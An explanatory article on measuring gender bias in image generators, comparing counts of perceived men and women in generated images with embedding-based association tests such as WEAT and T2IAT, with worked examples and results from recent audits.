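# Measuring gender bias in image generators: association tests and counts of men and women

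## From reaction times to image embeddings: what a reader needs first

A text-to-image model, or image generator, is a program that draws a picture from a written prompt, such as Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's GPT Image or Google's Gemini image models. People use these programs to make stock photographs, advertisements and illustrations, and the pictures often contain people whose gender the prompt did not mention. Gender bias here means that the generator systematically favors one gender in such cases, for example by drawing men for one job and women for another.

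Auditors, the researchers who test image generators for bias, measure gender bias in two main ways. A proportion count is the share of images in which a viewer or a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) labels the person as a man or a woman. The auditor then compares that share with a chosen target, such as one half. An association test converts the images into lists of numbers and calculates whether the numbers for pictures of a concept, such as a career, are closer to those for pictures of men or of women. Counting is much more common. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, reviewed 36 papers and found that most of them classified the people shown. They note that "gender" in this literature can only mean perceived gender, since a generated person has only an appearance. Only six of the papers considered more than two genders.

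Most readers can follow a count without help, but they need more background for the association test, which was developed in social psychology and then adapted in computational linguistics.

### How a generator fills in what the prompt leaves open

The prompt "a photo of a doctor" specifies the medium and the occupation, but not the doctor's gender, age, hair or clothes, the room, or the lighting. A photograph of a doctor has to show most of these. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) gives the example "A robot and its pet in a tree", which leaves open the kind of pet, the viewpoint and the visual style.

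Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from a grid of random numbers, or visual noise. Guided by the prompt, a neural network estimates which part of the grid is noise, and the program removes some of it. After dozens of repetitions, the grid has become a picture. Details that the prompt left open emerge along the way, apparently not all at once. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to read the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partway through its 28 steps and answer questions about the finished picture. About 3,000 of the questions concerned things the prompt had not specified, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was just "capital letter a". Answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint were nearly as good at step 6 as they ever became. Answers about clothing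 and hair, which are among the cues viewers use to judge gender, improved a good deal by step 21. This is consistent with such details settling gradually, although a poor early answer might also mean that the language model failed to extract information that was already there.

Whether the doctor comes out as a man or a woman therefore depends on both the random starting noise and the regularities that the network learned from captioned pictures in training. If most pictures with "doctor" in the caption showed men, the noise will tend to resolve into a man. *Is the Elephant Flying?* (2022) used a similar example early on, in which the prompt "doctor talking to a nurse" might give disproportionately many male doctors and female nurses.

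A neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", describes a person without stating gender. The matching gendered prompt is "a photo of a female doctor". *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026), a study of where diffusion models resolve details that a prompt leaves open, uses both kinds, including "photo of a person" and "photo of a man wearing casual clothes".

Because the noise differs on every run, auditors can learn almost nothing about the tilt from one picture. A male doctor could come from a generator that always draws men or from one that draws them half the time. Ten pictures are not much better, because a generator that draws men and women equally often would still produce seven or more men about 17% of the time. Its chance of producing seventy or more men in a hundred pictures is roughly 1 in 25,000. So auditors run the same prompt many times with fresh noise.

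Auditors also have to report results separately for each model and prompt. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) gave four neutral prompts to GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image. For "a human being", GPT Image generated almost only men and Gemini mostly women. Men made up under 15% of the people in Gemini's images for all four prompts, while GPT Image departed from its usual male default when the prompt was "someone". Pooling the two models would have made the imbalance look far milder than it is in either one.

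### Embeddings, CLIP and cosine similarity

An association test requires a measure of how similar two images are. To get one, researchers use an encoder, a model that turns an image or a text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, usually hundreds of them. These numbers locate the item in a space where similar items lie close together. Comparing the images pixel by pixel would not work well, because two photographs of the same surgeon against different walls have few matching pixels.

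The most important encoder here is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that share a single embedding space. The team trained them to match 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. Training moved each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in its batch of 32,768. The task included no gender labels, but an image's embedding can reflect anything in the picture that helps to predict its caption, and web captions often mention men and women.

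"Towards" and "away" refer to cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results), and the bottom is the product of the two lengths. The result is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the lengths are already 1, as in CLIP's training, the dot product alone is the cosine (*Generative Models*, 2026).

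As a two-dimensional example, suppose an encoder places a picture of a man at (1, 0), a picture of a woman at (0, 1) and a picture of a doctor at (4, 3). The doctor's embedding has length √(16 + 9) = 5.

- Doctor and man: (4×1 + 3×0) / (5×1) = 0.8
- Doctor and woman: (4×0 + 3×1) / (5×1) = 0.6

The doctor picture is closer to the man than to the woman by 0.2. Moving it to (8, 6) would not change this difference, because similarity depends only on direction. In real embeddings, pictures of men and women are not at right angles, because both show people and share most of their content. The differences that auditors work with are therefore much smaller than 0.2.

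### The Implicit Association Test

The idea of comparing a concept with two poles at once predates image generators. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* with a thought experiment. A person first says "hello" to male faces and male names, and "goodbye" to female faces and female names, as fast as possible, which is easy. The person then says "hello" to male faces and female names, and "goodbye" to female faces and male names. Responding to only the faces or only the names would still be easy, but responding to both together is slow and full of errors because people already associate faces and names of the same gender. The slowdown measures that association.

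In the real test a participant sits at a computer and sorts words with a left and a right key. With flowers and insects, one order of the five steps is:

1. Flower names go left, insect names right.
2. Pleasant words go left, unpleasant words right.
3. Both tasks alternate: flowers and pleasant words left, insects and unpleasant words right.
4. The first task reverses: insects go left, flowers right.
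5. Both tasks alternate again: insects and pleasant words left, flowers and unpleasant words right.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are training. The score is the mean response time in step 5 minus the mean response time in step 3. The 32 psychology students were on average 166.8 milliseconds slower on the insect-and-pleasant pairing. To put this on a common scale, the researchers divided the mean difference by its standard deviation across the students, which gives the effect size, d. Using logarithms of the times, which reduce the influence of very slow responses, d was 1.35. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Half of the students did the steps in the opposite order because the order had some effect on the gap. Over this test and a parallel one on musical instruments and weapons, the gap averaged 223 milliseconds when the easy pairing came first and 129 when it came second.

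All three experiments in the 1998 paper were valence tests, which measure liking by using pleasant and unpleasant as the two poles. A footnote adds that the same procedure can measure stereotypes if the experimenter picks other categories, and this variant is the one that matters for gender in images. A stereotype test pairs two concepts, such as career and family, with male and female, and neither concept has to be more pleasant than the other. Someone may like women and still sort "office" faster with men's names than with women's.

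### Similarities in place of response times

In 2017, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, adapted the IAT, whose validity in people psychologists still dispute, to word embeddings. Embeddings have no response times, so the paper's Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosine similarity instead. By analogy, two words that people sort quickly together should have embeddings that lie close together. The embeddings came from GloVe, which gives each word 300 numbers based on the words that occur near it, in this case across 840 billion words of web text.

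A single pair of words proves little, because most words have several meanings. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft of the same work, explains that a small set of words represents each concept. Every set came from an existing psychological study, so the researchers could not pick words to suit themselves.

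There are four baskets. X and Y hold the targets, for instance career words and family words. A and B hold the attributes, for instance male words and female words. Everything starts from the association score of one word w:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

This is the doctor calculation again, with averages over a basket in place of one man and one woman. A positive score means that w lies nearer to the male words. The effect size compares the two sets of targets:

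d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

d is the gap between the average career score and the average family score, divided by how widely all the scores spread (their standard deviation). The arithmetic is the same for pictures. If the doctor picture scores 0.2, a second career picture scores 0.4, and two family pictures score 0 and −0.2, the averages are 0.3 and −0.1. The gap is 0.4, the standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.22, and d is about 1.8. The maximum is 2, which d reaches only when all career items share one score and all family items share a lower one.

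Dividing all four scores by a hundred shrinks the gap to 0.004 and the standard deviation by the same factor, so d is still 1.8. A large d therefore means that the two groups of scores overlap little. The difference in similarity may still be small, and a person looking at the pictures might not notice it.

The permutation test estimates how easily chance could produce the observed gap. It pools the targets, splits them into two sets of equal size in every possible way, and recomputes the difference between the summed scores for each split. The p-value is the share of splits whose difference is at least as large as the observed one. (The printed formula uses a strict "greater than", and the text beside it describes permuting attribute words, although the formula permutes targets.) The four pictures in the toy example allow only six splits. The true split gives the largest difference, so p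 is 1/6, or about 0.17, and the result is not statistically significant despite the very large effect size. With eight words in each target set, there are 12,870 splits, and p can fall below one in ten thousand.

Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every IAT finding they tried. In the embeddings, men's names were more strongly associated with career words over family words than women's names were, with d = 1.81. The online IAT on which that test was based, with about 39,000 participants, gave d = 0.72. For mathematics against arts, d was 1.06 in the embeddings and 0.82 in people; for science against arts, it was 1.24 in the embeddings and 1.47 in people. The career test used the names as targets and the career and family words as attributes, while the other two tests used the gendered words as attributes. Swapping the roles leaves the numerator of d unchanged but alters the standard deviation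 in the denominator, so the choice affects d.

The WEAT effect size of 1.81 and the IAT effect size of 0.72 can be compared in direction but in little else, so they do not show that the machine is more than twice as biased as a human. The IAT's standard deviation describes how much people differ from one another, while WEAT's describes how much words differ. According to Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, the embedding gives something like the average association of everyone who wrote the text, with no way to observe the variation between writers.

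A variant of the score, computed for the names of 50 occupations, correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of workers in each occupation who were women in the United States in 2015. "Bias" in this sense can therefore include accurate associations as well as stereotypes. "Nurse" is associated with women partly because of a stereotype and partly because most nurses are women, and we can't tell from the score how much each contributes.

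### From words to photographs, and from encoders to generators

Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, adapted the test to photographs as the Image Embedding Association Test, leaving WEAT's formulas unchanged. They replaced the original IAT's words with pictures found by searching for those words, preferring plain backgrounds. For "family", they kept only pictures with equal numbers of men and women. They ran the pictures through two encoders, iGPT and SimCLRv2, both trained on ImageNet without labels. In both, men were closer to career and women to family, with d = 0.62 and 0.74 respectively. For science versus liberal arts, d was 0.44 in iGPT but indistinguishable from zero in SimCLRv2 (−0.10).

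The photographs were the same both times, so the disagreement must come from the encoders, which Steed and Caliskan meant to test. An audit of a generator instead tests the pictures and uses the encoder as the measuring instrument. In *T2IAT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) hold a CLIP encoder fixed and feed it pictures generated by Stable Diffusion. *I-CARE* (2026) also applies the image test to generated pictures, to compare a generator before and after "unlearning", the deliberate removal of a concept from a trained model. Wang and colleagues also adapt the formulas. They compare each concept's pictures with pictures from gendered versions of the same prompts, whereas Steed and Caliskan use one pair of attribute sets for both concepts. Tests of encoders and audits of generators share a difficulty, because every similarity depends on both the picture and the encoder, and an encoder such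 as SimCLRv2 or iGPT has associations of its own that affect how it processes any picture.

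## The case for counting the men and women in the images

Anyone can check a count of men and women by looking at the images, whereas an association score depends on the encoder used to compute it. If an auditor reports that 77 of 100 pictures of people at work show men, a skeptic can recount them and point out the faces that the auditor misread. Users also ask about bias in terms of counts. A picture editor who orders 100 images of engineers, for example, wants to know how many will show women.

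Counting requires only the images, so auditors can apply it to commercial products whose developers publish neither the model nor its training data. It also measures the effects of anything the developer has built around the model. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, noticed that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 always rewrote their prompts before generating an image. For example, it expanded "A Doctor" into a paragraph about a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. Customers get the combined result of the rewriting and the model, and counting the men and women in the images measures that result.

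The main advantage of counting is that an auditor can set an acceptable share of women in advance, then report how many percentage points a generator misses it by. If a generator falls 29 points short, 29 more pictures in every hundred would have to show a woman instead of a man to meet the target. An association test's effect size, such as 1.8, can't be converted into a number of pictures.

### One share, two targets

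Let W be the number of images that show people perceived as women, and M the number that show people perceived as men. The share of women is

f = W / (W + M)

The formula excludes images that show nobody, or nobody whose gender a viewer can make out. The deviation from parity is f − 0.5. The deviation from the workforce is f − w, where w is the share of women among the people who do the job. In both cases, a negative number means too few women.

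*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) reports both for Stable Diffusion, using US labor statistics for w. Two results from the audit, each based on 100 images, show how much the verdicts can differ.

| Prompt and model | Women in images | Women in workforce | Deviation from parity | Deviation from workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, SD 3 Medium | 58% | 87% | +8 points | −29 points |
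| Construction worker, SDXL | 3% | 4% | −47 points | −1 point |

The images of nurses pass a test of parity because their surplus of women is within the margin of error, which is about 10 points either way for 100 images. They fail badly when compared with the nursing workforce. The images of construction workers are about as far from parity as possible, yet they match the American workforce almost exactly.

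Sometimes even the direction of the measured bias depends on the baseline. Hammad and Sowah found that 29% of the astronauts drawn by Meta's Emu were women. That is 21 points below parity but 12 points above the share at NASA, where women make up 61 of 360 astronauts.

Averages over many jobs need more care than they usually get. Gupta and Brown's "stereotype score" is the deviation from parity without its sign, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the much newer SD 3 Medium both average about 29 points. On the average workforce deviation, SD 3 Medium does better by almost seven points (−20.4 against −27.1). The results differ because the workforce deviation keeps its sign, not because the two measures have different targets. In a signed average, a surplus of women among pilots offsets a shortage among nurses. And because the workforce shares of the 20 jobs average almost exactly one half, the average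 workforce deviation is nearly the same as the overall shortage of women relative to parity.

Statistics cannot show which target is right. Parity can be applied to every prompt without outside data, but under it a realistic picture of a building site counts as a serious fault. The workforce target makes existing inequality the standard, and it depends on the country and on how the auditor matches a prompt to an official category. "Cleaner" could mean janitors, of whom about 29% are women in the United States, or maids and housekeepers, of whom about 89% are. The four models drew between 8% and 20% women, so they fall short of both figures, by 9 to 81 percentage points depending on the model and category. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46% and advise caution about it.

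The results for DALL-E 3 show why the choice of target matters. Hammad and Sowah audited its images of 30 professions, with 50 images for each, and found more women than men in 28 of the professions. Women made up 73% of the pilots in the images, compared with 5.8% of real pilots according to one survey. The share in the images is 23 percentage points above an equal split and 67 above the survey figure. Hammad and Sowah ask whether this is over-correction but leave the question open.

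The dispute between parity and realism largely disappears for a prompt that names no job, such as "a person". About half of all people are women, so both standards give nearly the same target share.

### What the large audits found

Most counts concern occupations, but *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) also covers other parts of life. It used 3,217 prompts: 1,405 everyday activities that American crowdworkers had described, 737 places, 500 objects, and 575 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Each prompt had five wordings, which began with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague". Five open models (two versions of Flux and three of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5) generated 40 images for each wording, for a total of 200 images per prompt from each model and 3,217,000 overall.

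An object detector then drew a box around each person in each picture. The vision-language model InternVL2-8B received only the contents of each box and labeled the person female, male or unclear. Cropping makes the model less likely to label someone male just because there is a lawnmower in the picture.

The team kept a picture only if all the people in it with a recognizable gender had the same one. For each model, it also dropped any prompt for which fewer than 100 of the 200 pictures qualified. These rules removed 923,705 pictures (28.7%) and left 2,293,295.

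Not all of those pictures showed nobody or a mixed group. In 302,829 of them (9.4% of the total), there were figures but none with a recognizable gender, such as infants, blurred people in the background, or a hand. Some of the remaining 620,876 were usable, but the team discarded them when it dropped whole combinations of prompt and model. It dropped 2,092 combinations, each with at most 99 usable pictures, so it discarded at most 207,108 usable pictures. Pictures of nobody, or of men and women together, therefore made up between 12.9% and 19.3% of all the pictures the models generated.

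Only 6% of the occupation pictures dropped out of the count, compared with 38% of the activity pictures. A count of doctors therefore covers nearly all the pictures a user would see, but a count of people doing everyday things covers less than two thirds of them. Critics of counting object to leaving out the rest.

Among the remaining pictures, occupations were the most polarized group, and most of them yielded almost only men. Women made up about 0% of installers and 1% of construction workers, but 96% of people in nursing jobs. Activities were more evenly spread, though the extremes matched familiar stereotypes. Women were 2% of the people in football prompts, 3% of those mowing, 68% of those doing laundry and 88% of those caring for babies. They appeared in 24% of the pictures about making money. Objects mostly clustered around 40% women. Some prompts were less neutral than the design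 intended. One cluster with 2% women consisted of activities with a "son", a word that itself explains many of the men.

Girrbach and colleagues could compare 365 of the occupations with the American workforce. Where men hold most of the jobs, the models exaggerated the male majority in 79% to 88% of occupations, depending on the model. Where women hold most of the jobs, the two Flux models exaggerated the female majority in just over 60% of occupations, and two of the three Stable Diffusion models did so in only about 41%. The third, SD 3.5 Large, did so in 53%, although the paper's text groups it with the other two. All the models seem to lean towards men, and some also seem to push women's jobs further towards women. The researchers suspect that the same exaggeration occurs in activities and places, but they have no real-life statistics to test this.

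Gupta and Brown's audit is much smaller and adds a comparison over time. They generated 20 pictures for each combination of 20 occupations, five prompt wordings and four versions of Stable Diffusion, or 8,000 in total. Men appeared in 76.4% of the pictures. In the ten occupations that the audit classed as historically female, men still appeared in 57.6%. The share of men rose from 77.0% in version 1.5 to 77.3% in 2.1 and 81.0% in SDXL, then fell to 70.1% in SD 3 Medium.

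They also conclude that newer models are more sensitive to wording, because the standard deviation of the male share across the five wordings rose from 9.6 points to 13.3. This is less convincing, since with only 20 pictures per wording, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 11 points. The effect of chance is largest when the true share is near one half, which might also explain why the historically female occupations, whose shares lay closer to one half, looked more sensitive than the historically male ones.

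*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* covers 3,200 images, 400 for each of four prompts from both GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image. In GPT Image 1.5, the share of men was 99.2% for "a human being" and 27.5% for "someone", a difference far too large to be chance. Across all four prompts, 70.6% of the people from GPT Image 1.5 were men, while 93.7% of those from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image were women, so not all image generators share the male default of the open models. None of the prompts names a job, so neither company could defend its model's default by pointing to the workforce.

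### Errors of the gender classifier

When there are two million pictures, a program labels them instead of people, so the counts reflect what viewers see only to the extent that the program agrees with viewers.

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, checked this against 6,000 hand-labeled images. SDXL, SD 3 Medium and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 each generated 20 images for each of 100 prompts. Two annotators labeled the images independently, agreed closely, and settled their differences afterwards. They saw a man in about 64% of the images and a woman in 24%. They could not label the other 12%, because the image showed no person, several people, or somebody's back.

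The team then ran seven automatic detectors over the same images and compared the resulting bias scores. The score is the average over all prompts of

|M − W| / (M + W)

The bias score is 0 if every prompt yields as many men as women, and 1 if every prompt yields only one gender. By the hand labels, SDXL scored 0.752, SD 3 Medium 0.730 and Dreamlike 0.631. Five of the seven detectors came within 9% of these values wherever they worked. The largest error came from CLIP-Prob, a method based on CLIP, which gave Dreamlike 0.801, 26.95% too high. CLIP-Prob therefore ranked Dreamlike as the second most biased of the three models, although it was the least biased by the hand labels.

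CLIP-Prob's gender labels were correct for 98.2% of the clear images it labeled. But it accepted an image only when CLIP was at least 90% confident, so it discarded 81% of the images that people had labeled without difficulty. This left three or four images per prompt. The bias score rises as samples shrink because it uses absolute values, so chance imbalances in either direction count as bias. A generator that drew men and women equally often would score about 0.18 on average with 20 images per prompt, and about 0.38 with four.

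Misreading is a separate problem, and it has a direction. All seven detectors were worse at recognizing women than men. Suppose a detector labels a fraction a of women correctly and a fraction b of men. If the true share of women is f, the detector will report

f′ = f × a + (1 − f) × (1 − b)

FairFace, one of the better detectors, correctly classified 88.3% of the women and 98.7% of the men. In a perfectly balanced set, it would label 0.5 × 0.883 + 0.5 × 0.013, or about 45%, of the people as women. Face++, with accuracies of 77.1% and 98.1%, would label about 39% as women. In a set with 10% women, FairFace's errors would cancel, and its count would also be 10%. Classifier error therefore can't account for audits in which three quarters of the people are men, but it can easily hide or create a gap of five points. A developer who claims that a generator has reached parity needs hand labels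 to show it.

The large audits vary in how well they guard against labeling errors. Girrbach and colleagues used InternVL2-8B, which labeled 228 of 229 test pictures correctly. Each was a photograph of one real person, so the test measured how well the model reads gender but not whether it rejects unusable generated images. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, and one of them checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 48. They also switched off its requirement to find a face first, so it labeled pictures whether or not they contained a face. Given how many pictures Lyu and colleagues' annotators could not label, some of Gupta and Brown's 8,000 labels may be for pictures that show nobody. Lyu and colleagues used a simple remedy. They ran a face detector before CLIP, discarded groups and cropped each picture to a single person, and the resulting bias scores were within 1.23% of the hand-labeled ones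 for all three models.

### Whether anyone should infer gender from an image

Some critics object to the labeling itself, however accurate it is. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that this dispute conflates whether a prediction is legitimate with whether a measurement is valid. A prediction is illegitimate, in their sense, if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. A measurement's validity depends on which claims it justifies. They hold that every algorithmic prediction of gender is illegitimate to some degree, because it presumes that an outsider can tell someone's gender from a face or a name, and because it reinforces the categories it uses. But they think totals built from such predictions can still be valid measurements of discrimination against people whom others perceive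 as women.

Generated images are about the mildest case Dong and Wang consider. A person who doesn't exist can't be insulted by a wrong label, and has no gender identity or other hidden fact behind the appearance for the classifier to miss. The remaining harm is that labeling these images makes inferring gender from appearance look normal, which Dong and Wang do not regard as trivial. They want auditors to define the concept narrowly, to draw conclusions only about aggregates, and to infer gender only where no reasonable alternative would do. A share of women per prompt meets the second condition because it is an aggregate. They also recommend averaging a classifier's continuous outputs instead of forcing each one into a category, but the audits above do not average them.

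Following the writer Julia Serano, they distinguish sexism against women and femininity from sexism against people who depart from gender norms. A count of men and women can measure only the first kind, which leaves a gap in the case for counting. Girrbach and colleagues offered InternVL2-8B "nonbinary" as an extra answer, and it gave that answer for 332 of 5,675,715 boxes. This may be because the generators almost never draw nonbinary people or because the labeler almost never uses the word.

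### Whether the ratio matters to people

Even an accurate count of the men and women in generated images could measure something that doesn't matter. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 1,881 participants to test whether the ratio of men to women affects people who view the images.

Participants thought they were evaluating a new image generator. They picked prompts from a list, saw four pictures for each, and judged how many looked like real photographs. Twelve of the prompts were occupations, six stereotyped as male (such as physicist) and six as female (such as nurse). The researchers had made all the pictures beforehand with SDXL and controlled how many of each four showed women. Afterwards the participants took an IAT that paired men and women with "brilliant" and "friendly" words. A positive score means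 a participant sorted faster when men and brilliance shared a key. The average scores were as follows.

| Pictures shown | Study 1 (833 people) | Study 2 (523) | Study 3 (525) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| None | – | 0.18 | – |
| All four stereotypic | 0.18 | – | – |
| At least three of four stereotypic | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women, two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All four counter-stereotypic | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

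In Study 1, participants who had seen counter-stereotypic pictures scored significantly lower than those who had seen only objects (p = 0.009). Stereotypic pictures did not raise the score, and balanced ones did not lower it. In Study 2, the counter-stereotypic group scored just significantly lower than people who had seen no pictures (p = 0.049), but not significantly lower than people who had seen objects (p = 0.25), a distinction the paper's abstract does not make clear. There was no effect in Study 3. Sim and colleagues suggest that political news may have worn participants out, since the study was run in February 2025, just after the presidential inauguration, but this is a guess.

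The average of the three comparisons between counter-stereotypic pictures and objects, weighted by the number of participants, is a reduction of about 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.23. The counter-stereotypic ratio may therefore have a small effect, but almost no real generator produces it. The pictures may also have differed in more than the ratio, since many came from prompts such as "woman physicist", and gender words can change the rest of a picture too. The experiments found no effect for the ratio that most auditors recommend. They don't rule out an influence of ratios, because participants saw only 48 pictures of people in one sitting, after a lifetime of seeing others. But the results don't support defending counting on the ground that balanced output makes viewers less biased.

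The same experiments give much better support to the idea that people care about the ratio. When Study 3 asked participants to choose a policy for image generators, 44% chose accurate workforce shares, 32.4% chose equal numbers, and 18.3% answered that it doesn't matter. Only 4% wanted counter-stereotypic output, and 1.3% wanted exaggerated differences. So about three quarters of the participants chose one of the two targets that auditors use. Women who had seen only objects mostly preferred accuracy, but those who had just seen balanced or counter-stereotypic pictures leaned towards equal numbers. Most men preferred accuracy whatever they had seen.

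Numbers are of little use to the public if only specialists can understand them. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, suspected that this was a problem and built an alternative. Their method generates many portraits for a prompt such as "a doctor", aligns the faces, and takes the median color of each pixel to make one composite face that represents the model's typical output. They then showed a sample of Americans either the composites or a conventional data table of three variables, and received 291 usable responses.

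Both the group shown the table and the group shown the composite faces detected the gender and skin-tone biases, and both trusted AI output less afterwards, by about 0.6 standard deviations. The study found no significant difference between the formats in comprehension, concern or confidence. This doesn't prove that they are equally good, but it is some evidence that ordinary readers can follow a table. Participants spent less time viewing the composites, at 56 seconds on average against 83 for the table. Republican participants, whose concern about AI bias was otherwise hard to raise, also expressed more concern after seeing the faces.

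A composite is quick to take in, but Ding and colleagues acknowledge that it shows the central tendency and removes the spread, so quite different sets of pictures can produce similar faces. If one generator draws men in 60% of its pictures of doctors and another in 95%, both composites might look male, and a viewer would need the count to tell the generators apart.

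## The case for measuring associations

Counting men and women works only when a viewer can tell the gender of the people in a picture and they all have the same one. Many generated pictures show nobody, only a blurred figure, or men and women together. Wang and colleagues gave this limitation as a main reason for developing the Text-to-Image Association Test (T2IAT), which they published in 2023. They call counting the naive way to measure association because it reduces fairness to showing men and women equally often.

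How much this objection matters depends on the prompt. Girrbach and colleagues, whose prompts also covered activities, places and objects, had to leave out more than a quarter of their pictures. But 23 of the 32 gender papers that Wan and colleagues surveyed tested occupations. A prompt that names an occupation usually produces a recognizable person, so most auditors who count men and women probably have to leave out a smaller share of their pictures.

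A stereotype can also appear in details other than the person's gender, such as clothing or setting. Suppose a generator draws as many women as men for "a person focusing on business", but gives all of them the dark suits and glass offices that it otherwise draws for "a man focusing on business". The count of men and women would be balanced, even though the default business scene is the one drawn for a man.

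Auditors can count such details too, if they know what to look for. Wan and colleagues describe one study that used an object detector to list items in pictures of men and women, such as ties and handbags, and another that trained a classifier to find items such as trousers. An embedding covers the whole picture, so the auditor needs no list. According to *Researchers’ tool finds bias in state-of-the-art generative AI model*, an article from UC Santa Cruz, the T2IAT team's own university, the test also captures the colors and warmth of the background. But the score doesn't show which feature produced it.

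The article also gives a practical motive for measuring associations, which was to avoid paying people to label pictures. That argument is much weaker now that auditors have programs that can label millions of pictures. But T2IAT still has an advantage over counting men and women, because it also works for concepts that don't involve people. For example, an auditor can use it to test whether pictures of insects look more like "pleasant" or "unpleasant" pictures.

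### How T2IAT works

The career test shows the procedure.

1. The auditor writes neutral prompts for two concepts. The template is "a person focusing on", followed by a career word such as "salary" or "office", or a family word such as "wedding" or "cousins". There are eight words for each concept, based on those in the IAT.
2. The auditor makes gendered versions of every prompt by replacing "person" with a male word (such as "man" or "boy") or a female word (such as "woman" or "girl").
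3. The generator draws ten pictures for each prompt.
4. CLIP's image encoder turns every picture into an embedding.
5. The auditor computes an association score for each neutral picture.
6. The auditor compares the average scores of the two concepts.

The association score of a neutral career picture x is

Asc(x) = mean of cos(x, a) over the "man" career pictures − mean of cos(x, b) over the "woman" career pictures

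A positive score means the picture is closer to the men's versions. The differential association, S, is the average score of the neutral career pictures minus that of the neutral family pictures.

T2IAT differs from WEAT mainly in its comparison sets. WEAT uses the same male and female words for every target, but T2IAT uses separate gendered pictures for each concept. A neutral career picture is compared with pictures of men and pictures of women focusing on careers, and a neutral family picture with pictures of men and pictures of women focusing on families. This keeps the scene roughly constant. If the auditor used plain portraits instead, an office scene would not closely resemble either set, and an accidental match, such as a gray background, could decide the score.

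Wang and colleagues use WEAT's permutation test, but they try 1,000 random splits instead of every possible one and count larger differences in either direction.

They also calculate d differently. WEAT divides by the standard deviation of all the scores together, which includes the gap between the two concepts and keeps d from exceeding 2. T2IAT divides by the pooled standard deviation, which normally means the spread within each concept, and this d has no upper limit. For two large sets of equal size, the conversion is

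WEAT's d = T2IAT's d / √(1 + (T2IAT's d)² / 4)

A T2IAT effect of 0.64 would be about 0.61 on WEAT's scale, but an effect of 1.49 would be only about 1.20.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a generator draws three neutral pictures for each concept. All the similarities in the table are invented.

| Neutral picture | Mean similarity to "man" versions | Mean similarity to "woman" versions | Association score |
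|---|---|---|---|
| Career: a man at a desk | 0.82 | 0.76 | +0.06 |
| Career: a man and a woman in a meeting | 0.80 | 0.76 | +0.04 |
| Career: hands on a keyboard | 0.78 | 0.76 | +0.02 |
| Family: parents and children at dinner | 0.79 | 0.78 | +0.01 |
| Family: an empty nursery | 0.77 | 0.79 | −0.02 |
| Family: a woman holding a baby | 0.76 | 0.81 | −0.05 |

The career pictures average +0.04 and the family pictures −0.02, so S is 0.06. The standard deviations within the two groups are 0.02 and 0.03, which pool to about 0.025, so d is about 2.4. WEAT's formula would give about 1.6 for the same scores.

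There are 20 ways to divide six pictures into two groups of three. Only the actual division and the same division with the groups swapped give a difference as large as 0.06, so p is 2/20, or 0.1. Six pictures are too few for a significant result, even with a d this large.

Under Girrbach and colleagues' rules, only the man at the desk and the woman with the baby would be counted. T2IAT uses all six pictures, including the empty nursery, which scores −0.02. An auditor would have to look at the pictures to find out why. For example, the generator may use soft colors both in its "woman" family pictures and in the nursery.

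### What moves the score besides the share of men

It helps to start with a simple case, in which nothing matters to the encoder except the gender of the person shown. Two pictures of the same gender are then more similar than two pictures of different genders by some fixed amount, g. If m is the share of men in the neutral pictures of a concept, and the gendered prompts always work, the average association score is

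average Asc = g × (2m − 1)

With 75% men and g = 0.08, the average is 0.04. In this case the association score is a count in different units, so an auditor might as well count. T2IAT can add information only when the images depart from this case. Some departures, such as suits, rooms and lighting, are what Wang and colleagues want to capture, but others distort the result.

Because S compares two concepts, it can miss a bias that they share. If a generator draws men in 90% of its career pictures and 90% of its family pictures, the two averages can cancel, and S will be close to zero. T2IAT's null hypothesis is that both concepts are equally associated with men and women, so a generator that draws men by default for both concepts can pass the test. To detect this default, an auditor has to look at the average for each concept separately or count the men and women in the pictures.

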